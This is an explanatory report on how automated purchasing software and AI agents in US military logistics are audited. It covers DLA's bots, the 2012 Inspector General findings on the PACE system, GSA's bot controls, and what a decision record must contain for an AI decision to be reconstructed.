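# Auditing the decisions of autonomous AI in military supply chains

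## What does software decide in a military supply chain, and who can demand an account of it?

A military supply chain is the network of agencies, contractors, warehouses and transport units that gets fuel, food, medicine and spare parts to armed forces. Software has handled parts of this work for decades, and it now forecasts demand, places orders, chooses which warehouse will ship an item and posts the accounting entries. A clerk or an officer has to approve only some of these actions. In this section, software "decides" when its output settles what happens next. The word doesn't imply intelligence, and some of the software that decides the most is fairly simple. Auditing such a decision means establishing afterwards, sometimes years later, what the software did, what information it used, under whose authority it acted and whether the result was right.

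Most of the published evidence is American, so the volumes and tools described below are those of the United States, though other countries' forces go through much the same steps. The central organisation is the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys, stores and distributes most of the consumable supplies and spare parts that the US armed forces use. It is part of the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. The trade news outlet MeriTalk (2026) puts the supply activity that DLA supports at $55 billion to $60 billion a year.

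### One spare part, from forecast to ledger

A hypothetical case involves a hydraulic seal for a transport helicopter. The seal is an ordinary part that costs little and wears out, but the helicopter cannot fly without it.

Software first forecasts how many seals the fleet will need from past orders, planned flying hours and similar data, and the forecast shapes how many the agency sets out to buy. Adarryl Roberts, DLA's chief information officer, said in October 2026 that some weapon-system parts take two to five years to procure, produce and deliver, MeriTalk reported. A bad forecast may therefore cause a shortage years after the software produced it, when the people who accepted it may have moved to other jobs.

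A mechanic who needs a seal sets off a requisition, a formal request to the supply system. Software can check the item number, whether the unit may order the item, how urgent the request is and where there is stock. It can then release a seal from a depot, place the request on back order, pass it to another source of supply or reject it. Requisitions and related messages pass through a routing hub, the Defense Automatic Addressing System. According to DLA's annual report for fiscal 2025, the hub processed more than 13 billion transactions for the department and other agencies. That figure counts messages rather than purchases or decisions.

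If stock runs low, the system raises a purchase request. If a long-term contract for the seal exists, software can issue a delivery order, which is an order under that contract on its agreed terms. Otherwise, software can invite quotations, compare them and award a new contract. A new award involves more judgement because it requires deciding which suppliers qualify, whether to reserve the competition for small businesses, whether the price is fair and who wins.

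Once the seals reach a depot, a warehouse management system can assign them a bin, choose which batch to issue first and schedule stock counts. DLA rolled out its new system to five distribution sites in fiscal 2025. It is also exploring automatic identification technology, such as barcodes and radio tags, to track inventory without manual entry. Molinaro (2025) reported in *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* that the agency was still working out the requirements for this technology.

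Software can choose the depot, carrier and route for the seal, and can delay shipping it to wait for a fuller load. When the seal arrives, the unit confirms receipt, and software compares the confirmation with the order and the shipping record. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) lists retrieving proof of delivery, a small part of this process, among the jobs that DLA has automated.

Each of these events should also produce an accounting entry. Software reduces the recorded value of the stock, records what the agency owes the supplier and charges the unit that ordered the part. When the entries and the warehouse records disagree, an employee at DLA usually has to find out why. Shawn Lennon, the agency's deputy chief financial officer, said in late 2024 that many employees were reviewing error transactions by hand and could not keep up. He hoped AI could take over some of the reconciling (Reece, 2025,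 *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support*).

The output of each step becomes the input of the next. If the forecast is wrong, the purchase can follow every purchasing rule and still leave the depot with 4,000 seals it doesn't need. Anyone who asks why has to trace the purchase back through several systems, and often several offices.

### How much the software does without a person

Software advises when it produces a forecast, a ranking or a warning and a person chooses what to do with it. It acts after approval when it prepares a transaction that a person must release. It acts alone when the transaction takes effect without anyone looking at it first. Even then, people write the rules and handle the cases that the software cannot.

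DLA has examples of all three, though the middle one is the hardest to document. *DLA Land and Maritime evolves acquisition to meet modern warfare demands* (Pray, 2025) mentions "buyer assist awards" alongside manual ones. The name suggests that software prepares the award and a buyer makes it. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) gives a clearer example from outside logistics. It quotes the command's general as saying that a human still checks all of the agents' work, while his staff decide task by task what to let the agents do unaided.

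In practice these arrangements can be hard to tell apart. A forecast is advice in name only if the purchasing system picks up the number automatically and no planner ever changes it. Approval may mean little when one person releases hundreds of transactions in an afternoon. An auditor needs to know what a person actually saw and could have stopped, which may differ from what the procedure manual describes.

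How freely software acts is also separate from what kind of software it is. A bot carries out a fixed sequence of steps in other systems, as a clerk would, using rules that someone wrote in advance. A forecasting model uses patterns learned from past data to produce an estimate. An AI agent uses a trained model to choose its own steps towards a goal, and acts through other systems. A simple bot can act alone all night, while a sophisticated model may only show a planner a number, and this is roughly the situation at DLA in 2026.

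### What is in use in 2026

Purchasing accounts for the largest volume of automated decisions on record. Roberts told an industry conference that DLA handles "about 10,000 automated contract orders per day", according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). DLA's annual report supports his figure, listing 3.6 million automated acquisition actions in fiscal 2025, or just under 10,000 per calendar day. It also reports 3.9 million total orders, of which 94% were automated and 90% took less than a day.

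The report labels nearly all of the automated orders as delivery orders, so in most cases the software was ordering under existing contracts. Software awards far fewer new contracts. *DLA's Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades* (Perry, 2025) gives results for a program that covers solicitation, evaluation and award. Between June 2023 and May 2024, the program issued over 400,000 solicitations and made about 151,311 awards worth $1.086 billion, or about $7,200 each on average. A related program set up 4,312 small long-term contracts, which together with 11,957 delivery orders came to $141 million.

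A team of 30 people ran all this. Perry says that doing the same work manually would have required more than 400 additional contracting specialists. A team that small must leave most individual awards to the program, and Perry describes its work as fixing faults, training staff, dealing with vendors and upgrading the software. One set of upgrades changed how the program decides whether to reserve a purchase for small businesses and how it evaluates firms owned by women. If the program misapplies such a rule, the mistake can affect every award the rule covers until someone notices, whereas one human buyer's misreading would affect only some of them.

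DLA's forecasting and supplier-risk models work on a smaller scale and mostly give advice. Reece reported over 55 AI models in March 2025 and Molinaro about 56 later that year, but both counts include models still in development or testing, so neither shows how many affect real decisions. One model flags vendors that might supply counterfeit or overpriced items, based on their past performance, their behaviour and known patterns of fraud. Another looks for long-term aviation contracts on which the agency could risk ordering larger quantities. DLA also set a target of 85% accuracy in forecasting weapon-system demand by the end of fiscal 2026. Some tools covered in the press are not in service. ExecutiveGov's *DLA Troop Support Teams Pitch AI, Digital Workforce Concepts*, for example, describes an early-warning tool for supplier risk that employees had only proposed.

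The armed services have their own tools. The Army's Weapon System 360 combines data on supply, repair parts and industrial capacity to project how ready a unit will be, according to DVIDS's *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* (2026). *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, August 2026) reports that the Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of operations. It is unclear from the name whether the engine recommends actions or takes them, and it is not yet in routine use. A Marine officer is developing a separate tool, the Logistics Capacity Estimator, to show commanders whether their units can support an operation. DVIDS's *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG* presents the estimator as an aid to commanders, who still make the decision.

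DLA's public position is that people make the decisions. *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Roberts wants AI to enable decisions and staff to make them. *Decision Advantage* (Chada, 2026), a DLA video, likewise says that AI analyses and recommends while people supply the judgement. The text accompanying the video also celebrates the automation of millions of acquisition actions. These claims are consistent only if "AI" excludes the purchasing software. An oversight rule that defined AI so narrowly would miss most of the decisions that software now makes alone.

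### Are DLA's bots AI agents?

Konkel (2026) reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, a September 2026 article for the news site Defense One, that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously at DLA. He attributed this to the agency's chief information officer. If that is right, some 200 programs are choosing their own steps inside DLA's business systems, though the agency's own publications suggest something more modest.

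The bot programme is several years old. Federal News Network reported about 20 DLA bots in 2019, and Defense One's *One Defense Agency is Building a Bot Army* (2019) gave a target of 75 by that September. Nextgov's *Defense Logistics Agency Enlists ‘Citizen Developers’ to Grow its RPA Bot Army* (2021) put the count at 120 or more, and the annual report for fiscal 2025 put it at 182. In November 2025 Molinaro wrote of "nearly 200 automations" and classed them as robotic process automation, the industry term for fixed-rule bots, while counting the AI models separately. DLA early on described the bots as handling structured, repetitive processes that follow established rules. In March 2026 Skelton still described "rule-based workflows", and the tasks she lists are clerical: routing referrals, generating reports and notifying suppliers.

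DLA's officials have mostly talked about agents as a future tool. *Modernizing Defense Logistics* (Martin, 2025), a paper written for the agency, lists agentic AI under future capabilities and treats bots as a separate, existing tool. In August 2026 the general who leads DLA's new transformation centre described agents that flag items in the background as a further step (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). Her deputy said that agentic AI had proven its worth, so some agents may well be in use already. But it would be odd if DLA had replaced all its bots with agents within a few months and ended up with as many agents as it had bots.

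The fixed-rule description therefore fits most of the nearly 200 bots, and probably almost all of them. "Running autonomously" can still be accurate, because a bot can run without a person while making no choices of its own. In 2019, the bots could work only while a human operator stayed logged in. DLA then moved towards unattended bots, which run without tying up an employee's computer, according to an earlier MeriTalk report.

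An auditor needs to know whether software is a fixed-rule bot or an agent. The auditor can read a bot's script to learn in advance what it will do with a given input, but an agent's instructions don't show this, so the auditor depends on a record of the steps the agent actually took.

### What auditability means

A decision is auditable if an authorised outsider can later reconstruct it from records and test whether it was permitted and correct. Because the outsider was not there and cannot rely on the memory of the people who were, the records must contain everything needed to do this.

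Whether a purchase was permitted and whether it was correct are separate questions. If the software buys 500 seals at a good price from a supplier that the government has barred, the purchase is still forbidden. If it stays within its spending limit and uses an approved supplier, but orders 5,000 seals because someone typed an extra zero into the stock table, the order is wrong even though it breaks no rule. Even a forecasting model that meets DLA's target will often miss, so the fair test of a forecast is whether it was reasonable given the data available that day. An auditor can apply that test only if someone kept the data.

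Live monitoring may let a supervisor stop a runaway ordering program within minutes, which no audit can do. But if the dashboard overwrites its figures every hour, an outsider cannot examine them later. An explanation is an account of why the software produced its output, and an explanation alone does not make a decision auditable. A language model can write a fluent justification for buying 5,000 seals even if nobody kept the stock figure it used. A simple bot with a complete log may be auditable even if it produces no explanations.

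DLA keeps test plans and demonstration videos for its bots, which Skelton says support auditability. They help by showing what a bot was built to do and how it behaved before release, but they cannot show what it later did to a particular order.

### Who can ask, and what they ask

Several kinds of outsiders can demand the record of the same purchase. The offices below are American, and other countries divide the work differently.

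| Who asks | What they ask about the seal |
|---|---|
| Financial auditor, who tests whether the accounts are accurate | Did this purchase happen, for this amount and in this year, and do the seals in the accounts exist? |
| Inspector general, who investigates fraud, waste and abuse | Did anyone manipulate the software or its data, or ignore signs that it was wasting money? |
| Property officer, who keeps the records of military property | Where is the seal now, who last held it, and who answers for it if it is missing? |
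| Accident investigator | Which batch went into this helicopter, who made it, and why did the system accept that supplier? |
| Legislature | Did the agency spend the money as the law intended, and which official was responsible for the software? |
| Supplier protesting an award | Did the software judge our quotation by the rules in the solicitation? |

A record that meets one party's needs can be useless to another. The financial auditor cares about totals and usually works from a sample, so may never see an odd decision about a single cheap seal. An accident investigator starts with that seal, perhaps years later, and needs to trace every step back to the factory. The protesting supplier has to act quickly and may see only part of the file, since the rest can include competitors' prices. An inspector general may want information that no transaction record contains, such as who changed the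 program's rules and when.

The financial auditor has so far had the clearest influence on DLA's automation. The agency's annual report for fiscal 2025 credits its acquisition staff with 49 bots that relate to 13 audit findings and will save 118,000 hours a year. The bots are partly meant to ensure that staff follow the required procedures. An auditor who wants to rely on the bots will have to audit them too.

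## What did auditors find when software bought parts and ran transactions by itself?

The Defense Logistics Agency's Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation system, or PACE, had been buying military parts without a human buyer. The Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General examined it in *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012), after Congress ordered audits of spare-parts purchasing for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The auditors concluded that PACE generally applied its rules uniformly. Most of the problems they found lay in the rules themselves and in how people supervised the results.

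### How PACE bought a part

DLA introduced PACE in May 2004 for purchases of up to $100,000, partly to free its limited contracting staff for more complex work. Each purchase request first went through exclusion tables, which listed the item numbers, item classes, priority codes and other features that DLA did not want the software to handle alone. Depending on the tables, PACE could run the whole purchase, stop before the award, stop after inviting quotations, or leave everything to a buyer.

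If a request passed, PACE posted it on DLA's online bid board, usually for 14 days. It considered only quotations that matched the solicitation exactly and came from suppliers the government had not suspended or barred. It then applied a pricing formula, chose a winner and issued the purchase order. If no quotation matched, or the price looked too high, PACE sent the purchase to a buyer. DLA's medical supply staff explained in a guide that a "successful PACE item is never viewed by a buyer".

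An option called Fast PACE could speed up purchases of up to $3,000 by letting the software evaluate quotations after three days. A $900 order for hydraulic seals, for example, might go from solicitation to award in less than a week. The table shows all the awards PACE made from fiscal 2008 to fiscal 2010.

| Award type | Who chose the supplier | Awards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast PACE (up to $3,000) | Software alone | 241,891 | $199 million |
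| Fully Auto (up to $100,000) | Software alone | 91,413 | $1,312 million |
| 2nd Look | A buyer, after the software proposed a winner | 177,102 | $569 million |
| Buyer Assist/Best Value | A buyer, after the software could not complete the award | 20,138 | $85 million |
| Buyer Assist/Manual | A buyer | 7,947 | $31 million |
| Blank | Not recorded | 83 | $1 million |

Fast PACE and Fully Auto together make up the fully automated awards, which totaled 333,304 contracts worth just over $1.51 billion. Nearly three quarters of these contracts were Fast PACE purchases, but they accounted for only 13% of the money.

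The auditors tested whether PACE had followed its exclusion tables, whether its logic worked as designed, and whether the data contained gaps or duplicates. None of the tests produced an error rate above 0.5%. That is a good result for software handling routine purchases, though 0.5% of 333,304 awards would be nearly 1,700.

### Signatures from officers who never saw the contract

Only contracting officers can commit the US government to a contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, they must ensure that a contract meets all legal and procedural requirements before entering into it. PACE placed a contracting officer's electronic signature on every fully automated award. The officers had agreed to this at the outset but received no notice before or after each award.

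The DoD Inspector General concluded that this practice broke two federal laws as well as the regulation. The Government Paperwork Elimination Act of 1998 requires an electronic signature to identify a particular person and indicate that the person approves the contents. A 2000 law on electronic signatures requires the signer to intend to sign the record. The auditors reasoned that officers who knew in general how PACE worked still could not approve, or intend to sign, a purchase order they did not know existed.

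DLA disagreed. Its lawyers pointed out that the 2000 law also recognises "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing the action at the time. They argued that PACE was the contracting officer's agent and that its system rules were the officer's instructions, so the officer's standing consent covered every order PACE issued under them. If the officer had to approve each order, they said, there would be no point in having an agent. DLA also complained that the auditors had cited no authority for their strict reading. The department's procurement policy director and its general counsel's office supported DLA.

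The auditors replied that an electronic agent's actions count in law only if they are legally attributable to the person being bound. Here the "person" was a federal agency, which only a contracting officer acting within their authority could bind.

DLA seems to have the stronger argument on what an electronic agent is, because the statutory definition describes software much like PACE. The auditors' point about authority is harder to answer, because an officer can intend to honour whatever the program signs without having done anything to ensure that a particular contract met the rules.

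The dispute also affected the accounts. If PACE's awards were not valid contracts, DLA may have had no valid obligations, or legal commitments to pay, to record for them. The auditors raised this doubt about the entire $1.5 billion. DLA held that a contract formed once the supplier performed the order. Either way, an officer's name on a contract was poor evidence that the officer had checked it, though an outsider reading the file could easily assume the officer had.

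The auditors recommended that DLA stop the practice and find a lawful alternative. DLA instead formalized the practice in November 2011, while the audit was still under way, by issuing a policy that designated PACE as the officers' electronic agent. Officers had to sign a statement that they consented to the automated signatures and intended the awards to be binding. The auditors thought this continued the status quo and asked DLA to reconsider.

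Federal rules require agencies to resolve audit reports within six months, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2012). The PACE report missed that deadline. It was still awaiting a management decision at the end of March 2013, almost ten months after publication. The DoD Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2013) listed it as one of two reports overdue for a decision and described action to reach one as in process.

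It is unclear whether or how the two sides settled the matter, but DLA kept awarding contracts automatically. Perry gives the job title of one member of the team behind the current program as "automated contracting officer", which suggests that named officers are still responsible for awards they do not individually review.

### A price rule that worked as written

A buyer who awards a contract must judge whether the price is fair and reasonable. PACE did this with a formula, using past prices adjusted for quantity and time, and it seems to have accepted quotations within a fixed percentage of the result. The department blacked out the percentage in the published audit, but the auditors' example of $22,500 on a $90,000 item implies that it was 25%. This matches an older regulation that barred officers from buying a spare part from a sole supplier if its price had risen by 25% or more within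 a year.

A 25% limit allows $750 on a $3,000 purchase, which may not be worth a buyer's time to question, but it allows $22,500 on a $90,000 purchase. The DoD Inspector General judged the rule generally excessive for the 91,413 automated awards above $3,000, which together cost more than $1.3 billion. The 12% of these awards that exceeded $30,000 accounted for 45% of the money, so a tighter limit on a fairly small number of purchases could have covered much of the risk.

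PACE followed its instructions, but the auditors showed that the rule was too loose and could let high prices through, so DLA could not be sure it was getting the best value. The finding does not establish that DLA overpaid by any particular amount.

DLA accepted this criticism. It had already changed PACE in December 2011 so that each of its supply chains could set its own percentage. It planned to allow different percentages for different price bands from April 2012, and to add tools by July for analysing the effects of such changes.

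### Price reviews that seldom covered automated awards

Reviews after the fact might have caught the problem earlier. DLA already required its three supply centres to check a sample of each month's small purchases for overpricing. The requirement did not specify how many automated awards the sample should include, and each centre decided for itself.

The aviation centre chose which purchases to review mainly by dollar value. In September 2010 its reviewers examined purchases between $83,828 and $99,999, none of which came from PACE. At the centre that buys medical supplies, clothing and food, the auditors read 50 review reports and found that only 27 of the 671 sampled awards (4%) came from PACE.

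The land and maritime centre reviewed PACE awards every month, but its analysts compared unit prices without allowing for the quantity ordered. Ten seals usually cost more apiece than a thousand, so this method can make a reasonable price look too high. PACE adjusted for quantity, so the reviewers were using a cruder method than the software they were checking.

The reviewers' conclusions were also hard to reconcile with their own figures. In December 2008, the PACE awards they reviewed for land equipment cost 80% more in total than the comparison purchases, yet they reported no significant overpricing. The auditors thought the 80% figure was probably wrong because the method was flawed, but they were concerned that nobody had suggested corrective action, even for awards the reviewers themselves had classed as unreasonable.

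An oversight supervisor told the auditors that staff discussed the results of the reviews informally with the responsible buyers. This may help a buyer do better next time, but a fully automated award has no buyer. If the pricing formula is at fault, the results have to reach someone who can change it. The auditors considered the reviews of limited value for improving PACE.

### Urgent orders in the ordinary queue

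US military requisitions carry a priority code from 01, the most urgent, to 15. When an item was out of stock, DLA sent every priority 01 request to emergency buyers, along with certain aviation requests coded 02 or 03. It left the remaining 02 and 03 requests to PACE because it doubted it had enough emergency buyers to handle them.

The DoD Inspector General identified 15,462 of these requests with known delivery dates. On average, the award came 23 days after the request and the goods arrived after about 75 days. A priority 02 request for 360 elastic bandages, worth $1,894, took 73 days to award and another 15 to deliver. A request for 40 medical headlamps took 84 days to award.

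It is unclear how much of the delay was due to automation, because the auditors did not compare these times with those of similar requests sent to emergency buyers, and on average more than two thirds of the wait came after the award. DLA said it had reviewed the audit's examples and found legitimate reasons for the apparent delays, but it agreed to assess the risk of leaving urgent requests in PACE. The routing was a staffing decision, and anyone investigating a late delivery would have had to look for it in the exclusion tables because the contract file for the bandages would not have explained it.

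### How DLA controls automated purchasing now

DLA's main response to the audit was the Automated Procurement Systems Internal Controls (APSIC) programme, which began its reviews in April 2012. Internal controls are procedures, human or automated, that prevent or detect errors and misuse in an organisation's transactions. DLA planned to check twice a year whether automated awards complied with the rules and matched what manual processing would have produced. Reviewers would also examine the pricing settings and confirm that contracting officers had completed their training and agreed to the use of their signatures. Separately, DLA said it ran regression tests, which check that a change to one part of the software has not broken another.

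The auditors wanted the samples to include purchases that PACE had passed to a buyer as well as those it had completed alone. They also wanted DLA to stop contracting officers from reviewing awards they were responsible for. The second request applies segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or program may control every critical stage of a transaction.

The programme remains part of the Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Logistics Acquisition Directive* (2000), as revised in January 2026. It now covers the automated system's results, its logic for judging prices and suppliers, the training and paperwork of contracting officers, reviews of automated award files, and price trends. A separate manual, DLAM 5025.06, sets out the procedures. These requirements address most of the oversight failings that the auditors found in 2012, but only the results of the reviews could show whether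 the programme works.

DLA was also replacing its older purchasing systems with a new one, EProcurement, and received approval for its full deployment in August 2012. The department's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in *EProcurement* that it could not verify that DLA had a robust programme for preventing and detecting theft and fraud. As part of the approval, DLA agreed to a trial by a red team, a group that plays the attacker to expose weaknesses.

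Exclusion rules still determine which purchases the software may handle. Under the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA)'s *Part 13*, the directive's chapter on smaller purchases, every item is a candidate for automated solicitation except services, items without a national stock number, and needs that DLA meets through delivery orders under existing contracts. Software specifications contain the criteria for excluding an item from automated evaluation or award.

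A senior purchasing official must approve any exclusion of a particular item or purchase request from automated purchasing. Staff record the reason, and each purchasing organisation reports its exclusions monthly. An auditor can therefore find out why a person took a purchase away from the software, but may find no explanation for one that stayed with it, because automation is the default.

Automated purchasing has grown since the PACE audit. PACE averaged about 111,000 fully automated awards a year, worth roughly $504 million. DLA's current program for one-time buys made over a third more awards in the year to May 2024, and their total value was about twice as high before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the two programs may count awards differently.

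A member of the team told Perry that the program provides sound decisions and removes human error. It may well prevent the slips a tired buyer would make, but people still choose its pricing limits and exclusions, as they did for PACE.

### Missing checks on a civilian agency's bots

PACE was a single large purchasing system, but an agency may have dozens of bots working across many systems, which raises a somewhat different problem. The US General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency that provides buildings and purchasing services to the rest of the government, had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones in December 2022. The GSA Office of Inspector General examined the controls around these bots in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024).

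GSA's policy required three kinds of monitoring. Managers were supposed to have an alert for any bot that read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorised to, but they never developed one. The employees who ran the bots, called custodians, were supposed to review activity logs every week, but they had no access to them. The programme was also supposed to review each bot annually before approving its continued use, but it did not complete these reviews.

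Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a revised policy without any of the three. The auditors found that GSA had made the changes in reaction to their questions, without fully assessing what its bots needed. Changing some of the requirements may have been reasonable, since a weekly log review for every bot is a lot of work.

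GSA's records of where its bots operated were also incomplete. Each computer system has a security plan that describes its connections and protections, and GSA's policy required these plans to list the bots that used the system. The auditors sampled 20 bots, which together used 16 systems. None of the 16 plans met the requirement, and seven did not mention bots. GSA responded by changing the requirement to a suggestion, then agreed after the audit to restore it.

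GSA also failed to remove people's access to retired bots promptly. It had assigned 56 custodians to its 24 retired bots, and 55 of them still had access after 14 days, the limit the auditors used. Seven custodians kept their access for almost ten months to a bot that handled social security numbers and other personal information. GSA had not removed the developers' access to any of the retired bots or the systems behind them. The programme's director said they had not considered how to retire a bot when they set up the programme.

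GSA accepted all the recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It argued that its policy required only that someone notify account managers within 14 days, and that it reduced the risk by promptly disabling unneeded bots. It also said that its controls made it technically impossible for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. The GSA Office of Inspector General replied that it had described this as a general risk of bots, not as an audit finding. The auditors reported weaknesses that could expose data, but did not report that anyone had misused a bot or that a bot had corrupted records.

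The same office had found in 2023 that GSA had no reliable basis for saying that its bots saved more than 240,000 working hours a year, because staff had not checked the savings with the people who used the bots. DLA publishes similar estimates for its own bots. The GSA findings suggest what an auditor should check at DLA, but they do not show that DLA's estimates are wrong or that its bots have the same security problems.

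### Which findings apply to learned models?

PACE and GSA's bots followed rules that people had written. Neither audit tested a model that learned its behaviour from data, so applying the findings to one requires some inference.

The weaknesses in human supervision apply most directly to autonomous AI. Like PACE, a purchasing model could put an officer's signature on a contract without the officer's knowledge. Reviewers who sample only the most expensive purchases would also miss the model's small awards. Staff could keep access to a model after it was retired, and an urgent request could sit in the wrong queue because nobody was assigned to handle it.

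The pricing finding depended much more on fixed rules. The auditors could read the percentage in PACE, work out what it allowed at different prices and recommend a change. A learned model might have no such percentage. It could accept a high price for one type of part and reject a similar price for another, and an auditor might discover this only by examining many awards or running test cases. Fixing it could also be harder, because retraining a model to correct one kind of decision may alter others, whereas DLA could change PACE's percentage for one price band and leave the others alone.

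APSIC would need some adjustment for the same reason. If DLA knows the rules, it can work out which supplier a buyer should have chosen and compare that with the software's choice. But a model that weighs a supplier's past performance against price may make a choice that two competent buyers would disagree about, so DLA would have to decide in advance how much disagreement was acceptable.

DLA's defence of its automated signatures would also be weaker if the software used a learned model. The agency argued that contracting officers knew the rules under which PACE acted and had consented to them. An officer can learn how a fixed pricing formula works, but it is much less clear what an officer would have to know about a learned model to consent in the same sense.

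DLA could still put fixed limits around such a model. Exclusion tables, spending caps and checks against the list of barred suppliers can stop an award regardless of how the software chose the supplier. These limits would be as easy to audit as PACE's were, but auditing them would not show whether the model chose well among the remaining suppliers.

The GSA findings are probably more serious for AI agents than they were for bots, because an agent has no script for an auditor to consult when nobody has checked the logs. An agent may use a system in a way that its developers did not anticipate, and if the security plan does not list the agent either, the agency may not know.

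## What must be recorded so that an AI decision can be reconstructed?

PACE's auditors learned most of what they needed to know from its written rules, but auditors can learn much less from such rules when a program relies on a forecast that changes every month or when an AI agent chooses its own steps. In those cases, an outsider depends on the decision record, which is everything an organisation stores about one automated decision: its inputs, the software version, the rules in force, the output, the authority and the resulting action. An audit trail orders these records and links each decision to its causes and consequences.

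### How one missing number can hide the reason for a purchase

Inventory software often buys more of an item when stock falls to a level called the reorder point. A standard formula is:

Reorder point = mean daily demand × lead time + z × daily standard deviation × √lead time

The lead time is the number of days between placing an order and receiving the goods, so multiplying it by mean daily demand gives the expected use during the wait. The rest of the formula adds a reserve for day-to-day variation in demand, which the standard deviation measures. The agency chooses z according to how much risk of running out it accepts. A z of 1.645 should prevent a shortage in about 95% of lead times if demand is normally distributed and each day's demand is independent of the others.

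Suppose the helicopter seal from the earlier example has a lead time of 90 days, a standard deviation of 3 and a z of 1.645. The depot has 430 seals on hand and on order.

| Forecast | Expected use in 90 days | Reserve | Reorder point | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a day | 360 | 47 | 407 | Do nothing |
| 5 a day | 450 | 47 | 497 | Buy more seals |

A forecast of 5 triggers a purchase, but a forecast of 4 does not. If the agency later revises the forecast from 5 to 4 and keeps only the latest figure, an auditor may conclude that the software malfunctioned. An auditor who knows that the forecast was 5 on the night of the purchase can reproduce the decision and then ask whether that forecast was reasonable.

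Other inputs could also have changed the outcome. With a forecast of 4, a lead time of 96 days would have triggered a purchase, but raising z to the 99% level would not have, because the reorder point would have reached only 426. If 100 of the 430 seals belonged to an order that the supplier had cancelled, the software should have bought more under either forecast. Nobody can know in advance which number an investigator will question, so the agency has to keep all of them.

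### The fields of a decision record

The table shows what a record of the purchase might contain, assuming a forecast of 5. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the seals | What an auditor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 02:14 UTC | Which rules and stock figures applied at that moment? |
| Software identity and version | Inventory program, version 4.2 | Which program decided, and has anyone changed it since? |
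| Settings | z = 1.645 | Would another setting have changed the result? |
| Inputs as they stood | 430 seals; forecast of 5 a day, issued on 1 March; standard deviation of 3; lead time of 90 days | Was the information right, and was it the latest available? |
| Rules and limits in force | Buy at or below the reorder point; spend no more than $25,000 per request | Was the purchase permitted? |
| Options rejected | Wait for the next check; move 80 seals from another depot | Did the software pass over something cheaper or faster? |
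| Output | Reorder point of 497; buy 300 seals | Does the result follow from the inputs and rules? |
| Authority | The policy that lets the program request purchases, and the official who issued it | On whose behalf did the program act? |
| Approval or its absence | No approval required; nobody reviewed the request | Did a person see this purchase and have a chance to stop it? |
| Action sent | Request 118 for 300 seals, sent to the purchasing system | Did the program send what it had decided? |
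| Result | Purchasing system accepted the request; depot received 298 seals on 5 June | What actually happened, and where are the other two seals? |

Some of these fields that look redundant are needed to trace errors. The output and the action sent should match, but a faulty connection between two systems could change 300 seals to 3,000. An auditor with only one of the two figures could not tell whether the error arose in the calculation or afterwards.

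The record needs an explicit entry when a decision has no approval, because a blank field could mean that no approval was necessary, that someone forgot to ask for one, or that the software failed to save it. Similarly, a few PACE awards had a blank award type, which left auditors unsure whether a buyer had been involved.

When a person approves something, the record should show exactly what they approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation from a user, but the firm's policy required an approval that named the recipient and the attachment, recorded on a separate authorisation server. The server had no such approval, so the email broke the policy, even though the user may have meant to approve it. An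 approval for the seals should likewise name the item, quantity, supplier and price that the official saw, though it could not show how carefully the official read them.

Storing more events does not make up for a missing field. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but omits the query and the data that came back. An auditor would know that the agent acted but could not reconstruct what it did. The paper distinguishes three possible outcomes when checking an agent against a rule: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. If a rule requires approval for purchases above $10,000 and no record has an approval field, compliance is undecidable for every such purchase, however many events the agency has logged.

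An agency can find such gaps early by starting from the claims it expects to defend. Zhao argues that a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our purchasing agent is safe" is too vague to qualify, but "Every purchase request the agent sent in March complied with version 3 of the spending policy" could, and the agency can use it to identify the fields it will need.

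### What an AI agent adds to the record

The inventory program makes one calculation and sends one request. An agent given the same job might look up the stock, search for a substitute part, read a supplier's data sheet, ask another agent about transport and then place an order. The final order shows little about how the agent decided on it.

The record of each tool call, meaning each use of an outside system, should include what the agent asked for and what it received. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes a reusable software component that writes an entry before and after each action and when an error occurs. Yu wants the entries to include the call's parameters, the request that triggered it, the time and the agent's chain of reasoning. Parameters are easy to omit. Yu's own short code sample stores the function's name but not its parameters. Zhao finds the same omission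 in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum audit fields cover the action requested but not details such as the recipient.

Retrieved documents are inputs, so the agency should keep the versions the agent read. If a supplier later corrects its data sheet, an auditor who opens the new version will not see the mistake that misled the agent. The agency also needs to keep the agent's standing instructions, because changing one sentence can alter its purchases as much as changing a setting.

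The log must include messages between agents because the agent that places an order may not be the one that caused it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which then uses a third party's tool to fetch sensitive data. If the log contains only the last step, an auditor will see what the second agent did but not that the first agent assigned the task. A purchasing agent that pays extra for fast delivery of seals may likewise be responding to a planning agent that called them urgent.

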